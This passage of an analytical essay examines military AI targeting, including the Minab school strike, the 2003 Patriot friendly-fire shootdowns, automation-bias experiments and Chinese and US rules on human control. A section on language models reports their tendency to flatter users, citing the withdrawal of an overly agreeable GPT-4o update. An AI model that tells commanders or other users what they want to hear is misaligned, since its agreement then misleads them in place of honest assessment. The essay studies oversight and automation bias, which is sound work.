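Closely connecting sensors, software and weapons makes a force faster, but it also gives faults more ways to spread, and jamming attacks the connections. In 2024 Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told a US congressional committee that Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, at first hit its targets in Ukraine about 70 per cent of the time, but that Russian jamming cut this to 6 per cent within weeks. A battery then needed about 17 shells for each hit instead of fewer than two, and better targeting software couldn't have made up the difference.

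Terminal guidance is one answer to jamming, but once the radio link is lost, the pilot can't call the drone back if a civilian car drives between it and the target, or if the program starts following the wrong vehicle. Both armies in Ukraine have also adopted a simpler solution, a drone that unrolls a thin optical fibre behind it. Radio jamming doesn't affect the fibre, so the pilot keeps control until impact, although the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

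Decoys counter sensors by giving them false targets. In August 2022 Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had attracted at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Decoys can deceive people as well as programs, but if every unit uses the same classifier, a decoy that fools one unit's copy will probably fool the others too.

Data can also be wrong without any enemy action. In September 2026 CNN reported that American special forces had used AI to help produce an intelligence report that falsely described a Chinese ship as carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft had already taken off to intercept the ship when further checks exposed the mistake. The operation could be stopped because someone had time to ask where the claim came from.

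### How one old record reached a missile

On the first morning of the war, at least two American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, in an error that nobody stopped. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* repeats a higher figure from Iranian state media of 168 children and 14 teachers.

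The site had once belonged to a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that satellite images showed walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings by 2018. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Analysts looked at the building again in later years but did not update the database.

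The old entry then moved along the chain. Maven drew on the database, and some staff at US Central Command, which ran the war, expected Maven to detect outdated or conflicting intelligence. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had also reduced the teams that assess the risk to civilians. No member of those teams reviewed the site, and the missiles accurately hit the wrong place.

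Three people told CNN that the target-development software had repeatedly displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab. This seems to conflict with the report that staff relied on Maven to find such problems. Both could be true if the software flagged the record's age but had no access to the analyst's note contradicting it. In that case, staff had a chance to intervene but did not take it because of the hurry of the first day.

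Most of the detailed accounts rely on one Bloomberg report, for which anonymous officials described an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. In March, officials had told the New York Times that human error, not new technology, was probably the cause. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that nothing indicates a fault in its software, though it has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. The company and the officials each have an interest in who is blamed. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN fact-finding mission nevertheless found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime.

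Tight coupling was only part of the problem. Targets moved quickly through the system towards the missile, but there was no link to carry the analyst's correction to the database. Kott and Alberts had expected machines to detect conflicting data, but this machine apparently never received any. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said that the failures went back years and involved several layers. Connecting the two systems in 2019 might have saved the school. Slowing the campaign might also have saved it, but only if someone had used the extra time to look at a recent photograph.

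The number of targets also matters. If one record in a thousand is wrong in this way and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such strike among 1,000 targets is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 63 per cent

An error rate of one in 1,000 would produce about 13 errors among 13,000 targets. The real rate is unknown, but a campaign of this size needs far better records than a small one to avoid a disaster.

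Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. The feedback loop Klare describes shows whether a strike has destroyed a building and whether another is necessary, but not necessarily that the building was a school, so an accurate strike on the wrong target can count as a success. Livingstone (2026) reports, in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, that a Ukrainian drone developer also saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab strike.

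Longer use of the software has not yet shown that it protects civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) studied early American uses of AI in Somalia and found no evidence that they reduced harm. According to its title, harm increased. That alone doesn't show that AI caused the increase, because the United States also attacked far more often in Somalia from 2017.

Engineers can design a network to keep working after losing a part. Li and Ji mention a French command system, Arcadia, that is supposed to keep its remaining data and continue assessing strikes after an enemy destroys a node or cuts a link. A node that keeps sending wrong information is harder to deal with, because there is no obvious sign that its data should be ignored. Li and Ji warn that algorithms will magnify the consequences of misjudgements at machine speed, and they call for human review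 and a traceable chain of responsibility.

### A new stage, or better software?

PLA Daily's 2019 test requires the main weapons, the organisation of forces and the way they fight all to change in kind. The American campaign in Iran does not meet it well. Its weapons were mostly aircraft and missiles of familiar types, including the Tomahawk, which entered service in the 1980s. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that early Tomahawks navigated by comparing the ground below with stored maps. The Patriot and Aegis air defences of the same decade could engage incoming missiles automatically once their operators allowed it. The method was familiar too, since the 1991 coalition also worked through a list of targets from the air.

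Changes in organisation are easier to find. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). If 20 people really can replace hundreds in wartime, headquarters will eventually look very different. For now, most of the new users probably do their old jobs with a better tool. Stanley called the campaign "data-centric warfare", a phrase that would also suit informatized war.

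The war in Ukraine is the stronger evidence for a new stage. Cheap drones have become one of the main weapons there, and in 2024 Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems. Yet people fly most of these drones over a radio link or a cable. Terminal guidance recognizes a vehicle and follows it until impact, which the pilot used to do. This is cognitive automation in the strict sense, but it covers only the last seconds of the attack.

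The results in Iran give another reason for doubt. Cooper said the campaign had achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days. By July, according to O'Connor, he was telling his superiors that the target list "had been mostly exhausted". In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few tankers dared to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Maven could help them find and hit targets faster, but it could not help them tell whether destroying those targets would make Iran give in.

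A defender of the stage theory could answer that a stage describes how armies fight, not whether they achieve their political aims, and that mechanized armies also lost wars. This is fair, but it weakens the claim that intelligence, in the sense of better decisions, now mainly determines success. Stocks of weapons still matter a great deal. Stanley doubted whether American supply chains could sustain a rate of 13,000 strikes in 38 days for months or years, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery which finds targets faster also runs out of ammunition sooner. Software is also limited by the computers available to run it, and Mazol named secure computing capacity as one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges.

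The evidence up to late 2026 therefore looks more like informatized war with much better software than a new stage of warfare. Clearer evidence of a new stage would be a war between forces with similar weapons and networks that one side won because it had markedly better AI. The wars in Iran and Ukraine don't provide this, because Iran was far weaker than the United States in the air from the start, and in Ukraine each side has quickly copied the other's successful drones.

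## 2003 to 2026: do people correct the machine?

Armed forces usually answer concerns about targeting software by pointing out that a person approves every strike. That approval protects people only if the reviewer would reject a bad recommendation. Accidents and experiments provide evidence on whether reviewers do this, and the best-documented accidents involve a machine much older than today's AI.

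### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, an American air-defence system, consists of a radar, a computer that classifies what the radar detects, and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s against Soviet nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fire at targets at the edge of space, most of which would have been enemy warheads. Patriot guards lower airspace, where friendly aircraft also fly. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked with Patriot for over 35 years, warned the army in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode.

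Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The crew queried the aircraft's transponder, got no reply and fired. Their missile killed both men aboard the Tornado.

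The crew could check very little. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. They lacked the codes for one of the identification modes that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The computer had already counted the missing reply as one sign of a missile, so when the crew queried the aircraft and heard nothing, they gained no independent evidence.

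The British inquiry estimated that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds, but the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, so its figure is probably more accurate. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

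After this, commanders added a second check by keeping the launchers on standby, so that Patriot couldn't fire until someone made them ready. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. As Hawley describes it, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile but did find a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed its pilot.

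The investigators disagreed about whom to blame. US Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that a military investigation attributed the loss of the F/A-18 to operators at two Patriot batteries. An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the army taught them. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed to unreliable identification equipment, a "largely automatic" way of operating and poor links between air-defence systems.

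Hawley diagnosed automation bias, which seems right as a description of the army's culture but fits the two decisions less well. A person shows automation bias only if he has other evidence to go on, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had almost none. A crew that knew Iraq's actual arsenal might have doubted the symbol, but this crew's training had covered generic threats and not false alarms. The officer in the F/A-18 case misunderstood what the machine would do with his order, rather than accepting a recommendation to fire.

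The number of friendly aircraft made even rare errors dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the computer mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile (an invented figure), it would raise about four false alarms along with the nine true ones. Almost a third of its alarms would then be false, even though it classified 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly. American Patriot units made 11 engagements, of which two, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. This rate excludes any false alarms that crews rejected, so it can't show how often people corrected the machine.

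After the second shootdown, the US Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to request permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to intercept.

### Rejecting good advice

The ban on firing guarded against trusting Patriot too much, at the risk of ignoring a true alarm. Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for the tendency to reject good advice from a machine. They divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

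*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the American cruiser USS Vincennes as an example of people rejecting a machine's correct output. In 1988 the ship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgment. The navy's inquiry found that crew members reported the aircraft descending while the ship's recorded data showed it climbing.

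A reviewer could avoid automation bias by rejecting every recommendation, or avoid aversion by accepting every one, so any useful measurement has to count both kinds of mistake.

### Friend or enemy: the aircraft experiments

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to judge each of ten pictures in which part of the aircraft was hidden.

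In most rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then gave them advice, which they could follow or ignore. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right about half the time, whatever the description.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, the rate was 20 per cent among those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those with some knowledge and experience, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginner's overconfidence, in which a little knowledge makes people trust AI too much.

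The curve is plausible, but it measures switching, which is sometimes the right choice. The task was also very hard. Participants identified 53 per cent of the practice pictures correctly, and guessing would have given 50 per cent. Many therefore had little basis for keeping their own answer. Real targeting software is presumably right far more than half the time, so these rates do not transfer directly to a headquarters.

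In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 took part for a tiny bonus in their course marks. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analysed the rounds in which an algorithm gave advice and participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

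| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice, without advice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, share of trials with wrong advice, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They were also much better at the task, and someone who can see the answer has less reason to take bad advice. But the difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of it. The comparison includes only 20 mistakes by cadets, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

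The figures for rejecting correct advice are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues say they used trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer. Yet they count 516 cadet trials, about as many as all the easier rounds with an algorithm's advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). The advice would have been right in about 258 of the 516. If the cadets' first answers were right as often as during practice, only about 60 first answers in those 258 trials needed correcting, but there were 229 rejections. Most of these were probably cadets keeping an answer that was already right. The finding that cadets and the public were equally averse may therefore not hold.

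Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the difference, and Defense One notes that West Point had chosen AI as a special academic focus for that year. The experiment can't separate the effect of education from the kind of person who becomes a cadet. The public also took the survey three years before the cadets did, when ChatGPT was not yet widely known. The cadets were not tired or under fire, and they made ten judgments in a survey that took about 12 minutes. The design couldn't detect errors of omission.

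In both experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the machine's advice. This probably protected them from automation bias, because someone who has already answered "enemy" has to change his mind to follow a machine that disagrees. A reviewer who opens a ranked list of targets sees the machine's answer first and may never form his own.

### What officers distrust

*AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of two experiments closer to real targeting, in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of a military targeting aid. They showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would do much collateral damage. Critics of the software usually fear the opposite, that people will trust it too much.

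This is better evidence about soldiers than a survey of the public, because the participants knew the work and the interface was realistic. But an officer who rejects a recommendation to bomb a crowded building may believe the algorithm has found the target and still think the strike would kill too many people. To tell whether he distrusts the algorithm, researchers would have to see how he responds to the same recommendation from a human analyst. Participants in an experiment also have no commander waiting for the next target, unlike the Israeli officers who described spending about 20 seconds on each name in Gaza.

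Studies of attitudes also find caution. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that American service members questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a comparably strong enemy. Their trust depended on the machine's technical features, how effective they thought it was, and regulatory oversight. *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) describes a conjoint experiment he ran in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges on AI for strategic decisions. He randomly varied several features of a described system to estimate how much each one mattered, and again no single feature determined trust.

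These survey answers show what officers think they should trust, which may differ from what they do trust by the 150th decision of a shift. If surveyed, the Patriot crews might also have said that a machine can be wrong.

### Lost skills and agreeable advisers

A person who relies on a machine may also become worse at correcting it. According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some skills for tracking aircraft had "atrophied". The army's choice of training caused this as much as automation did. Hawley adds that operators who only monitor a system are slower to notice something abnormal and to take over.

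Medicine offers more direct evidence about AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to detect growths. In procedures done without AI, experienced doctors found growths in 28 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so something else may also have changed. A similar loss of skill among targeting staff would be hard to notice, because a strike on the wrong building doesn't always come to light.

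The Australian Army Research Centre discusses a related worry, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. Soldiers who leave ethical choices to software may lose the ability to make them. The worry is reasonable, since other skills decline this way, but nobody seems to have measured the effect in an armed force.

Language models add a different problem, because they tend to agree with their users. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it was too flattering. Suppose a commander writes that the enemy will attack in the north and asks a model to assess this. If the model would agree whether he is right or wrong, its agreement is no evidence that he is right, but he may still count it as a second opinion.

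This is a strange form of automation bias, since the commander defers to output that has been fitted to his own views. Asking for an assessment before stating his view would reduce the problem, but not with a system that has learned his habits from earlier requests, as the Chinese "digital chief of staff" seems to do. Controlled tests with commanders appear to be lacking.

### Two hundred recommendations a day

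To illustrate the effort careful review takes, suppose that software makes 200 recommendations a day and 5 per cent of them, or 10, are wrong.

| | Quick review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Time per recommendation | 20 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Time for all 200 | 67 minutes | 10 hours |
| Share of errors the reviewer catches | 30% | 80% |
| Errors that get through | 7 | 2 |

If a staff without the software would need 30 minutes for each recommendation, all 200 would take 100 hours. The software is then about 90 times faster with a quick review and 10 times faster with a careful one. A force that promises careful human judgment therefore cannot also claim the 90-fold gain.

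The careful reviewer works almost nine hours longer and stops five more errors, or about 107 minutes for each error. That is a long time to spend preventing a wasted shell, but very little to spend preventing a strike on a school. Five reviewers could share the ten hours of work and finish in two, so a commander in a hurry can still have careful review if he has enough people, though armed forces want the software partly because it needs fewer people.

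The table leaves out good recommendations that a reviewer rejects. If he rejects 10 per cent of the 190 good ones, he loses 19. In air defence, each of those mistakes might let a missile through, while in a planned bombing campaign someone could reconsider most of the targets the next day.

Better software would make fewer errors, but it might also make the reviewer less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose the software improves until only 1 per cent of its recommendations are wrong, or two a day. If errors are so rare that the reviewer catches only one in ten, an average of 1.8 a day get through. That is almost as many as got past the careful reviewer of the worse software, though the new reviewer may have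 spent far less time checking.

### What might help

The most common proposal is training, and Patriot shows how hard it is to do well. After 2003 the army taught crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. In a 2006 test of new software and a larger command post, crews again shot down friendly aircraft, this time in simulation, under conditions similar to those of 2003. Hawley reports that they had been poorly prepared. In its assessment for the 2013 fiscal year, DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, still judged training inadequate for complex engagements. In 2017 Hawley wrote that courses hadn't become substantially longer and that operators still moved to other jobs before mastering this one.

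The Patriot record is evidence against short courses and rote drills, but not against training in general. The cadets' results are more encouraging, although their education was not randomly assigned. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a brief introduction to AI could even increase reliance on AI if people go from knowing nothing about it to knowing a little.

The Defense Science Board wanted exercises with "unbriefed surprises", according to Hawley. Airports already do something similar by inserting pictures of fictitious weapons into the X-ray images their screeners check. In an exercise, organizers could plant known errors among the real recommendations a targeting staff reviews. This would keep reviewers alert and measure the share of errors they catch, for which the example above used an invented figure.

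Another remedy is to display how confident the software is. In the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, cadets switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as "extensively" tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, and it was sensible given the label. But the adviser labelled as well tested was no more accurate than the other, so the label misled the cadets. A confidence figure helps only if the software is wrong more often when the figure is low.

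If the figure is accurate, it can save a lot of time. Suppose the software marks 50 of the 200 recommendations as doubtful, and these contain 8 of the 10 errors. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each doubtful recommendation and 20 seconds on each of the others needs 3 hours and 20 minutes and misses three errors. If the marks are unrelated to the errors, the 50 contain only two or three of them, and the reviewer misses almost six in the same time. Even an accurate warning has no effect if staff dismiss it, as some reportedly did before the strike on the school in Minab.

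Explanations have mixed effects. In the Israeli experiments that Schneier describes, features that explained a recommendation reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Less aversion helps when the advice is right, but an explanation that is merely persuasive will also lead people to accept bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding increased misplaced trust. The designs that worked best made people engage critically with the output and verify it independently.

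Requiring reviewers to justify their decisions is one way to make them think before they accept a machine's advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and two colleagues at Harvard tested interfaces designed to make people do this, for example by asking for their own answer first. In an experiment with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals, these interfaces reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. People liked them least, so military users may turn them off if they can choose the settings. If an officer has to write a reason only when he rejects a recommendation, the rule will push him towards approval, so it should apply to both decisions. Writing 200 reasons at one minute each would take over three hours, and a tired officer could paste in the same reason every time.

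A second reviewer helps if their mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's. If two quick reviewers each miss 70 per cent of errors independently, both will miss 49 per cent (0.7 × 0.7), so about five errors in ten will get through instead of seven. If they miss errors because the screen they share doesn't show them, both will miss the same ones and seven will still get through. A useful second check therefore needs another source of information, such as a recent photograph or a list of schools from outside the targeting database. The Tornado might have survived if the battery had been able to contact someone who knew where friendly aircraft were. The standby rule that followed was also a second check, but it depended on an order that two people could understand differently.

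### Compared with what?

A machine that people rarely correct may still do less harm than people working alone, because people also make mistakes without it. The cadets misidentified 23 per cent of the aircraft during practice, with no advice and no time limit. The Vincennes crew overruled the better source. Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and the Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable one. Operators directing every step by hand might have been too slow for some of those missiles.

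A randomized trial could settle this for a particular task. Some crews would work without the software, others would review its recommendations, and the software would handle the same cases alone. The cases would need known answers, and software errors would have to be as rare as in real use. Crews would work full shifts, because a short test of alert volunteers reveals little about how crews perform at the end of a long night. The crews without software should get the extra staff and time they would have in practice. Researchers would count wrongful attacks and missed targets separately, since a commander may accept many of one to avoid a single case of the other.

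Honeywell's photograph search had roughly this form, but it was small and tested only how people looked for enemy soldiers. The aircraft experiments couldn't provide the comparison because the advice in them was right only half the time, so it couldn't help anyone.

Whether people correct the machine probably depends on the system. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that a criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another, and they want debates to name the system. An officer with a minute to judge a radar track can do little beyond what he was trained to do, while one with a day to examine a building can order a new photograph. If a trial found that the software was as accurate alone as with a reviewer, the reviewer would be adding delay without improving accuracy. The case for keeping him would then have to rest on who should answer for the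 decision.

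## 2025 and 2026: what armed forces and governments require of the human commander

Nearly every Chinese, American and international text on military AI from 2025 and 2026 includes a promise that a person will stay in charge of lethal force, but that person's job varies widely. An officer may approve each attack, watch a machine that attacks by itself, or give the machine its orders and learn the result later. In any of these roles, the officer could be present without exercising much judgement. How much he exercises depends on what he knows when he must decide and how long he has to think.

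### Chinese calls for automation

In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for the armed forces to make more use of unmanned systems and AI, and he singled out AI when he discussed military modernization at a Politburo study session. The August issue of *China Military Science* carried two articles on the subject, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site that summarised Bloomberg's reporting. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote that algorithms should produce the best plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time. Scholars from his university and the National University of Defense Technology proposed a smaller role for AI, in which algorithms would help commanders process information and develop plans so that people and machines could decide together more effectively.

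Zhu would take some decisions away from the commander that the scholars would leave with him. Both proposals appeared in the same issue, which suggests that PLA theorists still disagree about how to divide decisions, seven years after Yuan Yun and his colleagues proposed dividing them by level of command. Zhu also expects AI to put the PLA ahead in psychological warfare and hopes fairly small investments will bring large strategic gains.

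On 14 July, PLA Daily called for an intelligent form of command and control to match a more complex battlefield. A more cautious article in the newspaper on 5 November argued that better sensors, faster computing and more precise action have made the battlefield more transparent, but that uncertainty remains in command and is now hidden in every link of the chain. The strike on the school in Minab fits this description, since the error lay in one old database entry.

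### Three phases and a commander who writes rules

On 12 November PLA Daily published the most detailed of these articles, by Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng. They expect people to move from in the loop to on the loop, and perhaps eventually out of it. They also divide the development of an intelligentized force into three phases.

In the first phase, added efficiency, a force keeps its structure and inserts AI at individual points. It collects data, tests the technology and gives people time to learn how far they can trust the machines. The second phase, restructuring, begins once the use of AI passes a critical point, which the paper does not quantify. Headquarters lose some layers, units from different domains combine, and machines gain partial autonomy. In the third phase, autonomous evolution, the whole system senses, decides, coordinates and improves itself. The paper insists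 that this does not simply mean removing people, and that more autonomy calls for more rules and supervision. By this description, the American use of Maven in Iran still belongs mostly to the first phase, because the software served headquarters with a familiar structure.

Today the commander sends orders down a hierarchy. Sheng and his co-authors want him instead to write common rules of engagement, limits of authority and a logic for coordination. He would thereby delegate decisions to a vast number of "micro-decision centres", in effect any drone, vehicle or battery that can sense and act. Such a force would act without waiting for permission and could fight on after an enemy had destroyed its headquarters.

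It would also copy its mistakes. An officer who misjudges one vehicle causes one wrong attack, but a faulty rule causes one wherever a machine meets the case that the rule gets wrong:

wrong attacks = machines × times each meets the case per hour × hours until someone corrects the rule

Suppose 500 machines share a rule that treats any truck with a tall aerial as a military command vehicle, and each meets a television van once every 100 hours. Together they will make five wrong attacks an hour. If headquarters needs three hours to notice the mistake and send a correction, they will have made 15 by then. Any machines cut off by jamming will keep using the old rule.

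Sheng and his co-authors want algorithms to keep learning during a war, because the side that improves faster gains more the longer the war lasts. They also want systems to be proven stable before they enter service, but further learning changes the program that was tested. A force could retest every update, which would slow the learning. It could also restrict what an update may change, for example by letting a drone learn to recognize new camouflage but not to add a new kind of target. Sheng and his co-authors don't discuss this choice.

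Their plan to hand low-confidence cases to a person could also overload him. Suppose a headquarters' systems make 300 decisions an hour and pass 2 per cent of them to an officer. He gets six cases an hour and has ten minutes for each. If an enemy jams the sensors and a third of the decisions become doubtful, he gets 100 cases an hour and has 36 seconds for each. The enemy then determines how long the officer can think about each case, and the cases he receives are the hardest ones.

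Sheng and his co-authors concede that even developers don't fully understand how such systems reach their decisions, and that it will be hard to say who is responsible for abnormal behaviour. This weakens their description of the commander as final arbiter. He would have final authority in principle, but he couldn't explain what the machine did or, in many cases, why he should be blamed for it.

None of these articles binds a Chinese officer. PLA Daily is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, and its editors would probably not print a proposal that the leadership had ruled out. A signed article on theory is therefore good evidence of what PLA members may argue in public, but not of what a battery commander's orders require. Those orders follow doctrine that the PLA keeps secret, including an outline for joint operations that it issued in November 2020. Xi's call has far more authority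 because he chairs the commission, but as reported it concerned getting more machines, not what their commanders must do.

### The American rules

The Pentagon has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012 and revised it in January 2023 as Directive 3000.09. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by whether it can act without further intervention by an operator. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) call this definition the most commonly cited one.

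The directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require anyone to approve each attack. What is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Weapons that defend ships or bases under an operator's supervision are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

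The directive applies to weapons. Maven recommends targets and leaves the choice to a person, so it seems to fall outside the special reviews, even though its recommendations may affect a strike more than a missile's guidance software does. According to official accounts, a person selected every target in Iran, including the school in Minab. Those strikes would therefore comply with a rule that required only that a person choose the target.

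In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to become an "AI-first" force and to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic, whose model Claude was then part of Maven, insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which it argued current models were not reliable enough to run. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out, and later barred Anthropic from working for the department.

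Both positions have some merit. A government can hardly let each contractor set its own rules for war, especially if those rules could change during the fighting. But no American statute forbids autonomous weapons in general, so under an "any lawful use" clause the human role depends largely on a directive that the department wrote and can rewrite. Anthropic's exception would have put one limit beyond the department's control, though it would not have settled how carefully an officer must examine a target that Claude had helped to find.

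### Skill as well as procedure

The Pentagon is also seeking "decision advantage" by spending billions of dollars on AI, networks and autonomous systems to speed up commanders' decisions, according to Military Times' *The Pentagon wants ‘decision advantage.’ Is that enough?* (2026). John Spencer, a retired army officer, told the newspaper that "the all-seeing eye is a myth", and that a unit's cohesion matters more than its speed. Jon Macaskill, a retired commander of Navy SEALs, worried about the departure of officers who fought after 2001. They know how quickly the situation on the ground can come to differ from the picture on a screen, and he doubted that databases of lessons learned can preserve all of this knowledge.

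RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study for the British Foreign Office, gives another reason for his worry. It finds that over-reliance on automated tools may reduce professional judgement. It also finds that staff need enough skill and experience to challenge a machine's output and to work when systems fail, but an approval procedure cannot supply this skill.

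Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, wants armed forces to assess how well person and machine fit together and adapt, not only how reliable the model is. This agrees with the case for testing them as one unit. It also means that a certificate for the software alone is little evidence of how well the next crew will work with it.

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe what happens to human judgement at five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the machine gathers data and a person decides. At the second, the machine arranges the options before the person decides. At the third, the person supervises a machine that carries out limited tasks. At the two highest levels, people authorise the system beforehand and are not involved when it acts. Annett and Giordano conclude that judgement moves into design and policy, while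 deliberation at the moment of action disappears. They think the risk comes less from autonomy itself than from passive supervision and unclear responsibility.

They propose compulsory human checkpoints when a situation escalates past set thresholds, transparent outputs, and logs that auditors can examine. These demands are sensible, but their definition of meaningful involvement is too loose to enforce them. It covers the ability to understand, allow, challenge "and/or" override the machine's outputs, at the point of decision "or through upstream design authority", so an engineer who set the system's limits a year before the attack could satisfy it.

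NATO's position is similarly general. In its 2021 AI strategy, the alliance called for clear human responsibility but did not require a person to approve each use of force. Hepworth and colleagues report that NATO has also adopted mission command, a philosophy of delegation in which a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and subordinates choose how to carry it out. The practice goes back to the Prussian army, and Western forces still apply it in quite different ways.

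### The talks in Geneva

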